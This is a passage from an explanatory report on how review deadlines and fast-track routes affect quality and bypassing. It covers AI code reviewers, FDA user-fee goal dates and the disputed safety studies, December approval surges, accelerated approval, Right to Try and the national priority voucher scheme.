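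*Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) describes a bigger slowdown at a company that adopted an AI reviewer. The average time to close a pull request rose from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes. Developers nevertheless resolved about 74 percent of the tool's comments, and most surveyed developers thought the code had improved slightly. The comparison was not randomized, and the trend varied between projects, so something else may have caused the increase. Still, an AI reviewer that answers in minutes can lengthen the whole process if its comments create more work.

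All these tools used models much weaker than today's. A current model might well find more faults and waste less of people's time, but a company would have to count the faults to find out.

### The missing experiment

The closest thing to a trial of a real gate comes from Meta. In *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale* (2026), Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues studied 15,794 diffs that a model had ranked among the riskiest 5 percent. Half went through ordinary review. For the other half, the system added a recommended reviewer and displayed a warning if the author tried to merge the change with the risk unresolved. Authors could override the warning by giving a reason, and the system logged each override.

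The extra step increased the number of comments by 6 percent and the rate at which authors abandoned their changes by 13 percent. The share of diffs whose final version fell below the risk threshold also rose by nearly 10 percent. The time from publishing a diff to merging it rose by only 0.45 percent. A second trial, on 5,372 diffs, compared two ways of choosing the additional reviewer. The better method increased the time reviewers spent looking at the code by 11 percent, with no significant change in total time. Reviewers spend so little of the total time examining code that they can apparently look harder without making authors wait noticeably longer.

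The measures of quality are indirect. A lower risk score is a model's prediction, and authors may have learned to lower the score without making their code safer. The trial has two larger gaps as evidence about bypass. Paraspatki and colleagues call the override rate low but give no figure, and a low rate is unsurprising when complying takes so little time. They also didn't vary how long authors had to wait for the additional reviewer.

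No published trial appears to have randomly varied the wait at a real safety gate and counted how often people then bypassed it. Microsoft and Meta came close with their reminder trials, which shortened the wait for randomly chosen changes. To measure bypassing, they would still have needed to compare how many changes in each group were merged without approval. They would also have had to separately count approvals given without a real review, because reminders put more pressure on reviewers.

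A software company could run this trial in a month with records it already keeps. A drug regulator is unlikely to run it, because that would mean randomly choosing some treatments to delay.

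## Drug review deadlines and later safety problems

### Fees in exchange for deadlines

In the late 1950s, the FDA approved most new medicines within a few months of receiving an application. Harvard News Office (2008) explains that reviews slowed as the agency added steps after disasters such as thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) notes that from the 1970s to the 1990s, critics complained less about the drugs the FDA refused than about how long it took to approve others. Companies couldn't legally sell a drug while they waited, so the pressure to speed up reviews fell on Congress.

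Congress responded with the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, which gave the FDA fees from drug companies in exchange for reviewing 90 percent of applications by set goal dates. According to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008), the FDA originally had 12 months for standard drugs and 6 months for priority drugs, which promise a significant improvement on existing treatments. In 1997 Congress shortened the standard goal to 10 months. The FDA can meet a goal date either by approving the drug or by telling the company why it won't.

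The FDA breaks no law when it misses a goal date. But Congress must renew the fees every five years, and it has linked renewal to the agency's record of meeting its dates. Carpenter and colleagues point out that a poor record could have cost the FDA tens of millions of dollars for staff. They also note that a late review can no longer count towards the 90 percent, so managers have less reason to hurry it. The pressure is greatest in the last weeks before the goal date and falls afterwards.

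The FDA can have little room for late decisions. By the end of September 2025, it had decided 27 standard applications from fiscal 2024 for new active ingredients and biological products on time, and two were overdue. If one of those 27 had also been late, the on-time rate would have been just under 90 percent, at least until the agency decided the four applications still pending.

Approvals got much faster after 1992. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* (2008) gives the average review time as 33 months in 1991 and 19 months in 2001. The average probably exceeded the goal because a goal date covers one round of review, and some drugs need several. These figures can't show how much of the improvement came from the deadlines, because the FDA's drug centre also grew from 1,041 employees in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005, and the extra staff might have sped up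 reviews without goal dates. Critics at the time were more worried about the fees, fearing that the FDA would depend too heavily on the companies it regulated.

### Approvals just before the goal date

Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn studied the deadlines separately from the fees. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (New England Journal of Medicine, March 2008) compared drugs approved in the two months before their goal date with drugs approved at other times. All the drugs were reviewed after 1992, so fees helped pay for the reviewers in both groups. The goal date also falls a fixed number of months after the company applies, whether or not the drug is dangerous.

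The study covered 313 drugs. The FDA was 3.4 times as likely to approve a drug in the two months before its goal date as at other times, and it approved 97 of the drugs in that window. KFF Health News reports that 14 percent of those 97 later had a severe safety problem, compared with 3 percent of the other 216. A severe problem meant withdrawal from the market for safety reasons or a black-box warning, the FDA's most serious label warning.

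The In Vivo Blog's *FDA's "Roadside Bombs" and "Insurgents"* (2008) gives separate odds ratios for the two outcomes, 5.5 for withdrawal and 4.4 for a black-box warning. The odds of withdrawal (the number of drugs withdrawn for each drug that stayed on the market) were 5.5 times as high for drugs approved just before the goal date. Because these problems are rare, the odds ratios are only a little larger than the ratios of the risks.

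Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn also found no relation between the length of a drug's review and its later safety, which counts against two other explanations for the safety problems. If fast review were dangerous in itself, the drugs with the shortest reviews should have had the most problems. The problems should have been most common after the longest reviews if the drugs approved near the goal date were simply difficult cases that took a long time to review. The finding suggests that the problems came from rushing at the end of the review. On this evidence, the FDA could shorten reviews without making drugs less safe, as long as nobody had to hurry the final decision.

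That conclusion is uncertain because two effects could have cancelled out. Difficult drugs may take longer to review, and the extra time may make them safer. The sample also included only 21 severe problems, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect of review length.

Harvard News Office reports that Carpenter's earlier mathematical model of how deadlines affect government agencies had predicted this pattern, so the researchers did not just stumble on it while searching the data. Still, Carpenter told reporters that nobody could point to a particular drug and show that another two months would have made the difference.

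### The dispute over the numbers

The FDA objected at once. Douglas Throckmorton, the deputy director of its drug centre, told a conference that the agency had tried and failed to confirm the figures, and that its own were "considerably different". According to The In Vivo Blog, he added that the agency approves almost every new drug at or just before its goal date, so the few approved at other times may be a poor comparison group. Yet Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn had counted only 31 percent of their drugs as approved in the two months before the date.

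Part of this gap may come from how each side measured the deadline. Carpenter and colleagues describe the review clock as starting when the company first submits the drug. If the FDA turns the application down and the company resubmits it, the new round has its own goal date. A drug approved on that later date would be on deadline by the FDA's count, but long past a deadline measured from the first submission.

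This would affect the safety comparison as well as the count. A drug approved in a second round has had its faults corrected and been examined twice. If the comparison group contained many such drugs, it might have been safer for that reason, even if reviewers had not rushed the other drugs. But these drugs also have the longest reviews, so the lack of any relation between review length and safety is some evidence against this explanation.

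Janet Woodcock, who ran the drug centre, denied that the deadlines affected safety. She called them "guidelines" and said the agency wouldn't approve a drug before it was ready. A spokesman added that the official in charge of new drug reviews had authorised managers earlier that year to miss a goal date if necessary. This slightly weakened the defence, because managers wouldn't have needed permission if they had always felt free to miss the dates.

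In July 2008 Carpenter published corrected figures and released his raw data. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* describes a 151-page memo in which he admitted leaving out "four or five" black-box warnings but said the FDA had missed some too. In the corrected figures, 15 percent of 88 drugs approved near the goal date had a severe safety problem, compared with 5 percent of 226 others. That made the risk about three times as high for drugs approved near the goal date, down from more than four times in the earlier figures.

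Chance alone would produce a gap as large as the revised one about one time in a hundred. But the gap amounts to only about nine drugs. About 13 of the 88 had a severe problem, compared with about 4 expected at the other drugs' 5 percent rate, and each side had accused the other of miscounting several drugs.

The 2012 paper by Carpenter and colleagues used a larger dataset and more controls. Its evidence on timing is strong. Under the original law, approvals of standard drugs clustered in the twelfth month of review. After Congress shortened the goal to 10 months, approvals in the tenth month became much more common and the peak in the twelfth month shrank. Approvals of priority drugs developed a peak in the sixth month that hadn't existed before 1992. Few things other than the goal date could have moved the peaks this way.

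Carpenter and colleagues analysed the safety of 337 drugs approved from 1993 to 2007. They adjusted for the disease, the year of submission, priority status, the number of earlier drugs for the same disease and the company's experience with the FDA. Drugs approved in the last two months before the goal date had 3.27 times the odds of a new black-box warning and 6.92 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. They also had more safety alerts and were somewhat more likely to have a dosage form, such as a particular tablet, discontinued, but the difference in discontinuations could have been due to chance.

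These estimates are very imprecise. The paper's standard errors imply that the true odds ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.2 to 9 for black-box warnings and from about 1.5 to 32 for withdrawals. The adjustments also can't remove every difference between the groups, because the FDA decides when to approve each drug. Reviewers might approve the clearly good drugs early and leave the doubtful ones until just before the deadline. Carpenter and colleagues matched similar drugs in the two groups to reduce this problem, but they could match only on characteristics in their data.

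Clark Nardinelli, the FDA economist who had answered the first study in 2008, replied with Schick and Lanthier in *Time Enough for Safety*. They argued that the 2012 dataset contained clear errors and that the analysis had left out obvious confounding variables, other factors that could explain the link. After correcting the data and adding controls, they found that the link between time pressure and later safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant.

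Their result weakens the case for a link but doesn't rule one out. When only a couple of dozen drugs have severe problems, a real effect can easily fail to reach statistical significance, especially after researchers add more controls. Neither side was neutral, since the FDA was defending its decisions and Carpenter was defending his finding.

The goal dates clearly affected when the FDA approved drugs, and Throckmorton's remark about approvals at or just before the date is consistent with that. The higher rate of safety problems is less certain. It appears in simple counts even after Carpenter's corrections, but it depends on few drugs and on disputed choices about data and controls. The studies give a reason to worry about rushed approvals, but they aren't firm enough to show how many dangerous drugs the deadlines let through.

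### Reviewers' own accounts

If goal dates do harm, it is most likely by rushing work at the end of the review. Carpenter and colleagues cite a 2003 survey by the Inspector General of the US health department, in which FDA staff reported having too little time to review and debate applications. Their concerns centred on the last part of the review, when the agency consults outside advisers about difficult drugs and settles the wording of the label. The Inspector General described a "rush to finalize drug labels at the end of the process".

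The label tells doctors what dose to give, which patients shouldn't take the drug and what side effects to look for. A hurried reviewer might be right to approve a drug but leave an inadequate warning on its label. That would fit the later black-box warnings, many of which may concern drugs that belonged on the market.

Carpenter and colleagues found some support for this account in records of the FDA's advisory committees, the panels of outside experts who discuss a drug's risks in public. In a sample of drugs approved between 1986 and 2006, those reviewed under deadlines were significantly less likely to go before a committee. Among the drugs with deadlines, those approved just before the goal date also seemed less likely to have gone before a committee, but this difference was statistically significant in only one of two analyses.

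Reviewers know better than anyone whether they had finished checking, and approval records don't contain that information. But staff in many workplaces say they need more time, so complaints alone don't show that reviews were inadequate. The survey is also more than twenty years old. Since then, the FDA has allowed managers to miss goal dates. For the most novel drugs, it now counts review time from the end of the 60-day filing period, which gives reviewers more time.

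### December approvals

Reviewers may also rush when no official deadline is near. In the working paper *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020) studied approvals in the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea. They found that 18.64 percent came in December, about two and a half times the average for the other months. Approvals also surged in the last ten days of each month. They rose in the week before Thanksgiving in the United States and in the week before Lunar New Year in the Asian countries.

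Official targets don't explain these surges, because target times differ from country to country and the FDA reports its output for a year that ends in September. Cohen and colleagues think regulators want to finish pending reviews before a break. Rejecting a drug would also finish its review, but the researchers suggest that regulators in a hurry lean towards approval because people praise an agency for the number of drugs it approves, while a rejection brings immediate complaints from the company and perhaps from patients. The harm from a bad approval may take years to appear.

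Drugs approved in December had about 20 percent more reports of adverse effects than comparable drugs approved at other times. The European estimate is fairly firm, but with the fullest controls, the true American difference could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 50 percent. In years when an unusually large share of American approvals came in December, there were also more reports per December drug, as one would expect if heavier workloads led to hastier reviews.

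Reports of adverse effects are a rough measure of safety because widely used drugs generate more of them. Cohen and colleagues adjusted the American results for how widely patients used each drug, and the December difference remained. They found no sign that December drugs were more novel or that regulators had left the hardest cases for the end of the year. Companies didn't seem to be exploiting the timing either. Drugs submitted to get a December goal date were no more dangerous than others, and the extra reports appeared only for drugs that the FDA actually approved in December.

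Cohen and colleagues estimate that rushed approvals cause between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year. The lower figure is based on 77 December approvals a year in the United States and the European Union. If a typical drug has about 1,200 reports, a 20 percent excess adds around 18,500 reports across those approvals, and 7.6 percent of them involve a death. This estimate is much more speculative than the surge itself, because a report lists a suspected drug without establishing that it caused the death, and the calculation assumes that more careful review would have prevented the whole excess.

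The calculation also leaves out the patients who benefit when a useful drug arrives sooner. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a laxer review could do more good than harm overall if regulators are usually too cautious. But that would be an argument for relaxing the standard all year, since a drug's safety doesn't depend on whether it is reviewed just before Christmas.

They suggest two remedies. A regulator could cap each month's approvals at twice the average of the previous 11 months, but this would do little in a typical American year, because December approvals are slightly less than twice the average of the other months. The regulator could instead hold drugs approved in a busy period for a final check in early January. The second remedy seems better because it delays only the drugs that reviewers may have rushed.

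The December results complicate the case against goal dates. If reviewers hurry before holidays even without a penalty for lateness, abolishing official deadlines wouldn't end the hurrying, and holidays might become the main deadlines.

### Fewer staff, same goal dates

In April 2025, the FDA began laying off 3,500 people, as Fierce Biotech's *Praxis faces FDA decision delay as analysts point finger at agency layoffs* reports. Crosscheck's *Did Trump Cut Funding to the FDA?* (2026) puts the loss at nearly 20 percent of the workforce. The agency had to meet the same goal dates with fewer people.

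The offices that review drugs seem to have lost a smaller share of their staff than the FDA as a whole. Fees paid for the equivalent of 1,224 full-time staff in the Office of New Drugs in fiscal 2025, down from 1,269 a year earlier, according to FDA figures. They covered more than 90 percent of that office's staff on the drug programme, which may have partly protected it from cuts. But the FDA filled only 24 of the posts it had promised under the fee agreement in fiscal 2025, after filling 100 the year before. Requests to approve manufacturing changes, which the same programme handles, were 33 percent above their five-year average.

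A headcount also doesn't measure experience. BioSpace's *FDA Misses Another Deadline Amid Staff Exodus, Structural Disruptions* mentions the retirement of Ladan Jafari, who had worked at the agency for more than 20 years and was chief of project management in the division that reviews lung and allergy drugs. In November 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026) described an agency still rebuilding its drug and biologics divisions. By then the agency had also quietly shelved a national priority voucher scheme for very fast reviews, according to *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, 2026).

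Reports conflict on how often the FDA met its review deadlines during this period. *FDA drug delays rise in Q3*, from Becker's Hospital Review, cites an analysis by the investment bank RBC Capital Markets, which found that the agency missed 11 percent of its goal dates in the third quarter of 2025, up from an average of 4 percent. *FDA Drug Reviews Held Steady in 2025 Despite Historic Staffing Losses*, from The FDA Group, cites an Endpoints News analysis of the 53 novel drugs approved that year, which found that reviewers met nearly all their dates. According to the FDA's own report, the agency met all 10 of its review goals for applications from fiscal 2024 and, on early figures, 8 of 10 for fiscal 2025.

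These findings can all be true. RBC looked at a single quarter, in which a few late decisions can change the percentage a lot. Endpoints counted only approved drugs, so it left out any still waiting at the end of the year.

The FDA can also move a goal date. If a company submits substantial new information during the review, the agency may class it as a major amendment and extend the review by three months. Fierce Biotech reports that the FDA did this to Rhythm Pharmaceuticals over additional analyses of data the company already had. Extensions may be good for safety because they give reviewers time they need, but a drug delayed this way can still count as on time, so punctuality is a poor measure of how long companies wait. The FDA sometimes misses the extended date too. According to Gibson Dunn's *Missed PDUFA Targets*, the agency moved the goal date for elamipretide, a treatment for a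 rare genetic disease, from January to April 2025 and then missed the new date.

The approval rate in RBC's figures fell to 73 percent in the third quarter of 2025, from about 87 percent in earlier quarters, which gives little support to the fear that overstretched reviewers were approving drugs too easily. Reviewers may have kept to their standards, or applications may have been worse. Some reviewers may also have met their goal dates by sending applications back, which would hurt patients if the drugs were good. The studies of goal dates and December approvals couldn't detect rushed rejections because they looked only at approved drugs. Any safety problems among the drugs approved in 2025 may take years to appear.

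### What the fees and the deadlines each do

The fees in the 1992 law pay for more reviewers, but the goal dates add no capacity. The dates can still save time when an application would otherwise sit untouched, and they let companies plan. But if reviewers are already busy, meeting a date means taking time from something else, such as another application, a meeting with outside advisers or the wording of a label. The goal dates can therefore put reviewers under pressure from impatient drug companies.

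Carpenter argued in 2008 that Congress should rely less on deadlines and more on a large increase in full-time staff. That fits the evidence, but the FDA has never had the fees without the goal dates, so nobody knows how much the fees alone would have sped up reviews. The current agreement runs until September 2027. RAPS's *PDUFA VIII* reports that the FDA has published proposed commitments for the following five years.

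Congress could keep the deadlines but soften the penalty for missing them. Cohen and colleagues mention grace periods, which researchers have proposed for other kinds of deadline. If a review finished two weeks late still counted towards the 90 percent goal, a reviewer with an unanswered safety question would have less reason to drop it. But reviewers might treat the end of the grace period as the new deadline, just as approvals moved from the twelfth month to the tenth when Congress changed the goal in 1997.

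## Fast lanes for drug approval

Goal dates apply to every drug application. Since the late 1980s, the FDA has also offered faster routes for selected drugs. It created the earliest ones under pressure from people who were dying while they waited for drugs to be approved.

### AIDS activism and accelerated approval

In the mid-1980s, patients could rarely get an experimental drug without joining a clinical trial, and the FDA took several years to approve a treatment. Anthony Fauci, who ran the US government's infectious disease institute, says in *Dr. Anthony Fauci Shares Insights on His Career* that this rigid approach worked well for other diseases but badly for HIV. Activists argued that approval took too long for a fatal illness, and the protest group ACT UP confronted FDA officials directly. *Fighting an Epidemic in Political Context* credits the confrontations with speeding up approval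 by at least two years.

New rules in 1987 let patients obtain experimental drugs outside trials, according to *Unproven stem cell–based interventions and achieving a compromise policy*, and a "fast track" for serious diseases followed in 1988. *The Role of the Food and Drug Administration in Drug Development* describes the rolling review that fast track allows, in which a company submits each section of its application when that section is ready instead of waiting to complete them all. This can save months without skipping any part of the review, because FDA staff read the early sections while the company is still writing the later ones.

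Before selling a drug, a company normally has to show that it benefits patients, for instance by helping them live longer. Under accelerated approval, which began in 1992, the company can instead show an effect on an indirect measure, such as the share of patients whose tumours shrink, if the FDA thinks the measure is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial while doctors are prescribing the drug. If the trial fails, the FDA can withdraw the approval.

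Tibau, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, put the head start from fast-lane approval at about three years. Little of this comes from faster work at the FDA, whose review might take just as long. Companies can apply sooner because they can see whether tumours shrink long before they can tell whether patients are living longer.

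### Late and failed confirmatory trials

Most accelerated approvals are for cancer drugs, and three studies have tracked their outcomes. Tibau and colleagues studied all those granted from 1992 to 2022. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* (Du, Zhang and Yang, 2026) covers approvals up to August 2025 that were based on trials with no comparison group. HealthDay's *AACR* summarises a smaller study of approvals with more than five years of follow-up.

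| Study | Approvals | Converted to regular approval | Withdrawn | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tibau and colleagues | 166 | 61% | 18% | 20% |
| Du and colleagues | 161 | 44% | 14% | 42% |
| HealthDay | 46 | 63% | 22% | 15% |

The three studies overlap, and the share of approvals still open in each depends mostly on how many recent approvals it includes. In all three, about a quarter of the approvals with a final outcome ended in withdrawal. Companies also withdraw drugs for reasons other than failure.

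A drug can be converted to regular approval without having shown a clinical benefit. In the smallest study, 63 percent of the approvals were converted, but only 43 percent of the drugs had shown a clinical benefit in confirmatory trials, according to AACR (2024), the cancer research association that hosted the study's presentation. When the confirmatory stage relies on an indirect measure again, the examination that the FDA put off never fully takes place. Earlier research cited by Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025) in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* shows that this happened with more than half of accelerated approvals.

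Many of the trials also run late. Anjali Deshmukh and colleagues studied approvals from 2012 to mid-2021. They found that 54 of the 100 trials completed or due by September 2021 were late, according to HCPLive. Half of those 54 had finished by then, typically a year late. Eglovitch (2023) notes in *Study* that manufacturers faced few consequences.

The health department's inspector general found a lower share of late trials. Its report, *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, counted 104 applications with unfinished trials in May 2022, of which 35 had at least one trial past its original completion date. Four of those 35 had trials between 5 and nearly 12 years late. The count leaves out trials that had finished late and includes many that weren't yet due, which lowers the share.

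In December 2022 Congress authorized the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before approval, or start within a set time afterwards. It also simplified the procedure for withdrawing a drug when the company doesn't carry out the trial with due diligence, according to IntuitionLabs.

Some evidence supports the requirement to start trials early. Among drugs that won regular approval, Tibau and colleagues found a median wait of 2.8 years if the trial was already running at accelerated approval and 5.6 years if it wasn't. Part of that gap arises because the wait is counted from accelerated approval, and a trial already running by then tends to finish sooner afterward. Companies may also be more willing to start trials early for drugs they believe in. Whatever the reason for the gap, patients spend less time taking an unconfirmed drug when the trial starts early.

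### What deferred review depends on

Accelerated approval defers part of a drug's review until after its release. Software teams do something similar when they review code after merging it, but they can usually reverse a bad change within minutes, while a patient can't get back months spent on a drug that didn't work.

Accelerated approval also weakens a company's incentive to finish its trials. Before approval, each day of delay costs the company sales. Afterward, it is already selling the drug, and the confirmatory trial can only cost it money or end its sales. Tibau and colleagues found that drugs with low benefit in their first trials took a median of 3.8 years to reach regular approval, compared with 2.4 years for the others. Drugs that carried a black-box warning from the start took 4.6 years, compared with 2.9. These findings fit the change in incentives but don't prove that it caused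 the delays, since trials of weak drugs may also take longer for other reasons, such as needing more patients to detect a small effect.

Deferred review therefore works only if someone other than the company can ensure the trial happens and act on the result. In a January 2025 report, the inspector general doubted that the FDA had managed this. Pharmacy Times (2025) quotes the report as calling the confirmatory trial the agency's main guardrail but "limited in execution". The FDA's new powers were then only two years old, so this criticism mostly applies to the system Congress had set out to fix.

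When a confirmatory trial does take place, it can reveal problems that the first review missed. The FDA first approved the cancer drug Tazverik in 2020. IntuitionLabs reports that two of the drug's approved uses ended in June 2026 after a safety problem emerged in its confirmatory trial.

Whether accelerated approval is worthwhile depends on how much patients gain from getting drugs early. Naci and colleagues estimated that 178,708 people on Medicare, the US insurance programme for older people, received cancer drugs early through accelerated approvals granted from 2012 to 2020. About 17 percent received a drug for a use that later lost its approval, and 45 percent received one that extends survival. The patients gained an estimated total of 76,164 years of life, an average of about five months each.

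But three approvals, for one skin cancer drug and two lung cancer drugs, account for 68 percent of the gains. The model also counts only whether patients are alive, not their side effects or quality of life, and it extrapolates survival from trial medians. Even so, a rule that made every company wait for survival data would have led to many deaths, mostly by delaying a few very good drugs that nobody could have identified with certainty in advance.

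### Right to Try

The Right to Try Act of May 2018 goes further by letting patients with life-threatening conditions take some unapproved drugs without the FDA's permission. Supporters expected it to help people who couldn't wait for the agency. After a year, only two patients had publicly said they used it, according to RAPS.

Companies have reported few uses since. The FDA's *Right to Try Annual Reporting Summary* lists 12 drugs supplied under the law from 2018 to 2022, 4 in 2023 and 5 in 2024. These are counts of drugs, so the number of patients could be much larger. The FDA did not use data on how the patients fared in its review of any of these drugs.

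If the FDA's slowness had been the main obstacle, many patients should have used the law to bypass the agency. But the law doesn't require companies to supply a drug, and a company hoping for approval has little to gain from giving an unfinished product to very ill people. Patients could also already get experimental drugs through the FDA's own access programme. Low use therefore doesn't show that patients were content to wait, but it does suggest that a way to bypass review gets little use when the product's maker doesn't want to take part.

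### The national priority voucher

Drug makers were much keener on the FDA's newest fast lane. On 17 June 2025 Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, announced the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher, which promised a decision in one to two months instead of ten to twelve. *FDA Commissioner Launches Pilot Program To Speed Review of Certain Drugs* (Florence and Turow, 2025) lists the original grounds for selection: addressing a health crisis, offering an innovative cure, meeting an unmet public health need or increasing manufacturing in the United States. The FDA added affordability that autumn. Makary valued a voucher at more than $100 million, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *Hazards Ahead for FDA's Drug Review Process*.

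A company could apply with a 350-word statement, and officials also approached companies that hadn't asked. An FDA fact sheet sets out the next steps. The company meets the reviewers to agree a timetable and deal with foreseeable problems, such as factory inspections. At least 60 days before the last part of its application, it sends in its manufacturing data and the proposed label. FDA staff review the sections as they arrive and write their own recommendation. They then discuss it with a panel of senior officials, modelled on the meetings in which hospital specialists agree on a cancer patient's treatment. At launch, the plan was for the panel to meet for one day.

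The one-to-two-month target covers only the last part of this process. If the manufacturing data arrive 60 days ahead, the FDA has some of the application for at least three to four months before it decides. Reviewers can also ask for more time.

### The dispute over who decides

The FDA defends the vouchers by saying they change only the speed of review. Its *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program* states that voucher drugs must meet the same legal standards for safety and effectiveness as other drugs, and that the centre that normally reviews the product still makes the decision.

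*FDA's new expedited drug program raises legal questions and concerns* (Perrone, 2026), an Associated Press report, gives a different account, based on seven current or recently departed employees. They said a committee of senior leaders voted on approvals and staff reviewers had no vote. George Tidmarsh, then head of the drug centre, reportedly declined to sign approvals because he doubted the programme was legal. After he left over an unrelated matter, the job of signing them was due to pass to Sara Brenner, the principal deputy commissioner, who looked into the programme's legality and also declined. Mallika Mundkur, the deputy chief medical officer, then took it on.

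Whoever signs certifies that the drug is safe and effective, and could face investigation if it isn't. Two senior officials' refusal to sign is a bad sign, but they reportedly objected to the scheme's legal basis, not to any particular drug. Congress passed laws creating earlier fast lanes but never passed one for the voucher. The FDA relied on its general authority to review drugs, and Dan Troy, the agency's top lawyer under George W. Bush, told Perrone that the commissioner has broad discretion over how to organise reviews.

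Other critics attacked the timetable. Peter Stein, a former head of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, called it almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", according to RAPS's *DIA*. Richard Pazdur, who briefly led the drug centre after Tidmarsh, said the aim should be an efficient process, not a promised number of months, according to Bloomberg Law's *Former FDA Drug Chief Warns About Focus on Speed in Voucher Plan*.

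The consumer group Public Citizen wanted the FDA to end the scheme. Its *Comments to the FDA about the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Pilot Program* argue that where a company makes a drug has nothing to do with the drug's safety, and that political appointees had too much influence over reviews. They also cite research finding 48 percent more safety-related label changes for drugs from the FDA's older fast lanes than for other drugs. That figure is only loosely relevant, because in those fast lanes the FDA often accepts thinner evidence from the company, whereas it mainly promises voucher holders a faster review.

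Finviz reports that critics in Congress included Representative Frank Pallone and Senator Bernie Sanders. Much of the suspicion was about politics more than speed. The White House repeatedly paired vouchers with announcements that a company would cut its prices, and Perrone's sources described staff rushing to vet two vouchers in time for a presidential news conference. Long waits made this possible, since companies would not make concessions for a faster review if the normal wait were short.

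Some large drug companies still stayed out. Reuters' *Some drugmakers quietly concerned about legal risk with speedy FDA review program* (2026) attributes their hesitation to possible legal risks. A later administration or a court might question an approval that rested on a hurried review, and the harm to the company could then outweigh the benefit of the months saved, which fits the break-even calculation for waiting.

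### Shelved, or paused

Makary left the FDA in May 2026, and the agency has issued no vouchers since. According to pharmaphorum's *Are Makary's priority review vouchers about to be canned?* (2026), Reuters reported on 12 November that the FDA had shelved the programme and that the panel of political appointees had stopped operating. Reuters cited internal documents and six people close to the matter. One source said that companies could still apply but that their applications would not progress. The health department denies that the programme is over and says the FDA is using comments from a June hearing to refine it.

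By then 12 of the 22 voucher drugs had won approval, five of them after Makary's departure, according to *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026). Nine remain in the programme, which implies that one has dropped out. Career scientists again oversee the timetables for those nine. Two of the nine are applications for psilocybin, the active ingredient in magic mushrooms, to treat depression, according to *FDA Shelves Fast-Track Drug Review Initiative* (Kuntz, 2026).

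### Where the saved months came from

Several voucher drugs reportedly won approval at least eight months earlier than usual. That saving is probably measured against the standard review, which takes about 12 months. Priority review takes only about eight months, so a drug that qualified for it could hardly have saved that much time. Holly Fernandez Lynch, a health policy professor at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that many of the voucher drugs might have qualified for other fast lanes.

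Part of the time saved came from starting earlier. Reading the manufacturing data two months ahead moves work forward without reducing it, and the FDA could do this for any company if it had the staff. Choosing easy cases also helped. Perrone's sources said reviewers nominated some of the early drugs because they could vet them quickly, so those drugs would probably have been reviewed faster than average under any system.

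More staff time for each voucher drug could explain another part, but the scheme added no reviewers, and the drug centre had just lost about a fifth of its staff. Any extra attention probably took reviewers' time away from other applications. If so, the voucher sped up some reviews by delaying others, and the average wait may not have changed. Nobody seems to have measured what happened to the drugs without vouchers.

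The clearest evidence that reviewers are examining less comes from the review of Eli Lilly's weight-loss pill, now sold as Foundayo. Perrone reports that Lilly asked the FDA to cut its usual 60-day check for completeness to one week, and the agency settled on two weeks. One person involved said key data on the drug's chemistry appeared to be missing, and that a senior official told reviewers they could overlook the regulations if the science was sound. The department declined to discuss the case but said reviewers can adjust timelines as needed.

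Cutting the check from 60 days to 14 saved about six and a half weeks. McGovern lists Foundayo among the drugs that gained eight months or more, so the shorter check accounts for less than a fifth of the gain. The rest could come from less idle time, more staff or a less thorough review, and the approval dates don't show which. Aaron Kesselheim, a professor at Harvard Medical School, told Perrone that the FDA can't do the same detailed review in one to two months and lacks the resources to try. He may be right about the resources, but reviewers don't spend all of a ten-month review reading the application. Records of the hours staff spent on each application would settle much of the argument.

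Reviewers did sometimes delay decisions. Reuters' *US FDA delays two drug reviews in new voucher program* (2026) describes internal documents showing that staff raised concerns about two drugs, including the death of a patient taking one of them. They postponed the decision on the other, a treatment for a rare blood disorder, by two weeks because of doubts about the trial data and the risk of abuse. Fernandez Lynch told Reuters that the delays were a very good sign. They show the target wasn't absolute, although two weeks isn't long to resolve doubts about trial data.

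Senior officials could also interfere to make reviews more cautious. Public Citizen cites a memo about the diabetes drug Tzield, another voucher product, in which the acting head of the drug centre described a predecessor repeatedly overruling career staff. The predecessor was reportedly blocking an approval.

### Too few drugs to judge safety

It is too early to say whether voucher drugs are less safe. The FDA approved the first on 9 December 2025, so none has been on the market under the scheme for a full year, and serious side effects can take several years to emerge. Some of the drugs also carry little new risk. The first approved was a generic antibiotic, and another was a higher dose of semaglutide, the weight-loss drug sold as Wegovy.

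Time alone may not show whether the fast reviews were sound. Carpenter's corrected figures put the rate of severe safety problems at 5 percent for drugs approved away from the goal date and 15 percent for drugs approved just before it. At the lower rate, fewer than one of 12 voucher drugs would have such a problem on average. At the higher rate, about two would, but there would still be a one in seven chance that none did. A clean record for all 12, or a single withdrawal, would therefore be only weak evidence about the quality of the reviews.

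## App store waiting times and updates that skip review

An app developer, unlike a drug company, can change a product after customers have it, because an installed app can fetch new content, settings and even code from the developer's server. This gives developers a way around a slow review. Apple's review times have risen and fallen sharply over the years, so it should be possible to check whether developers make more unreviewed changes when reviews are slower.

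### From nine days to two

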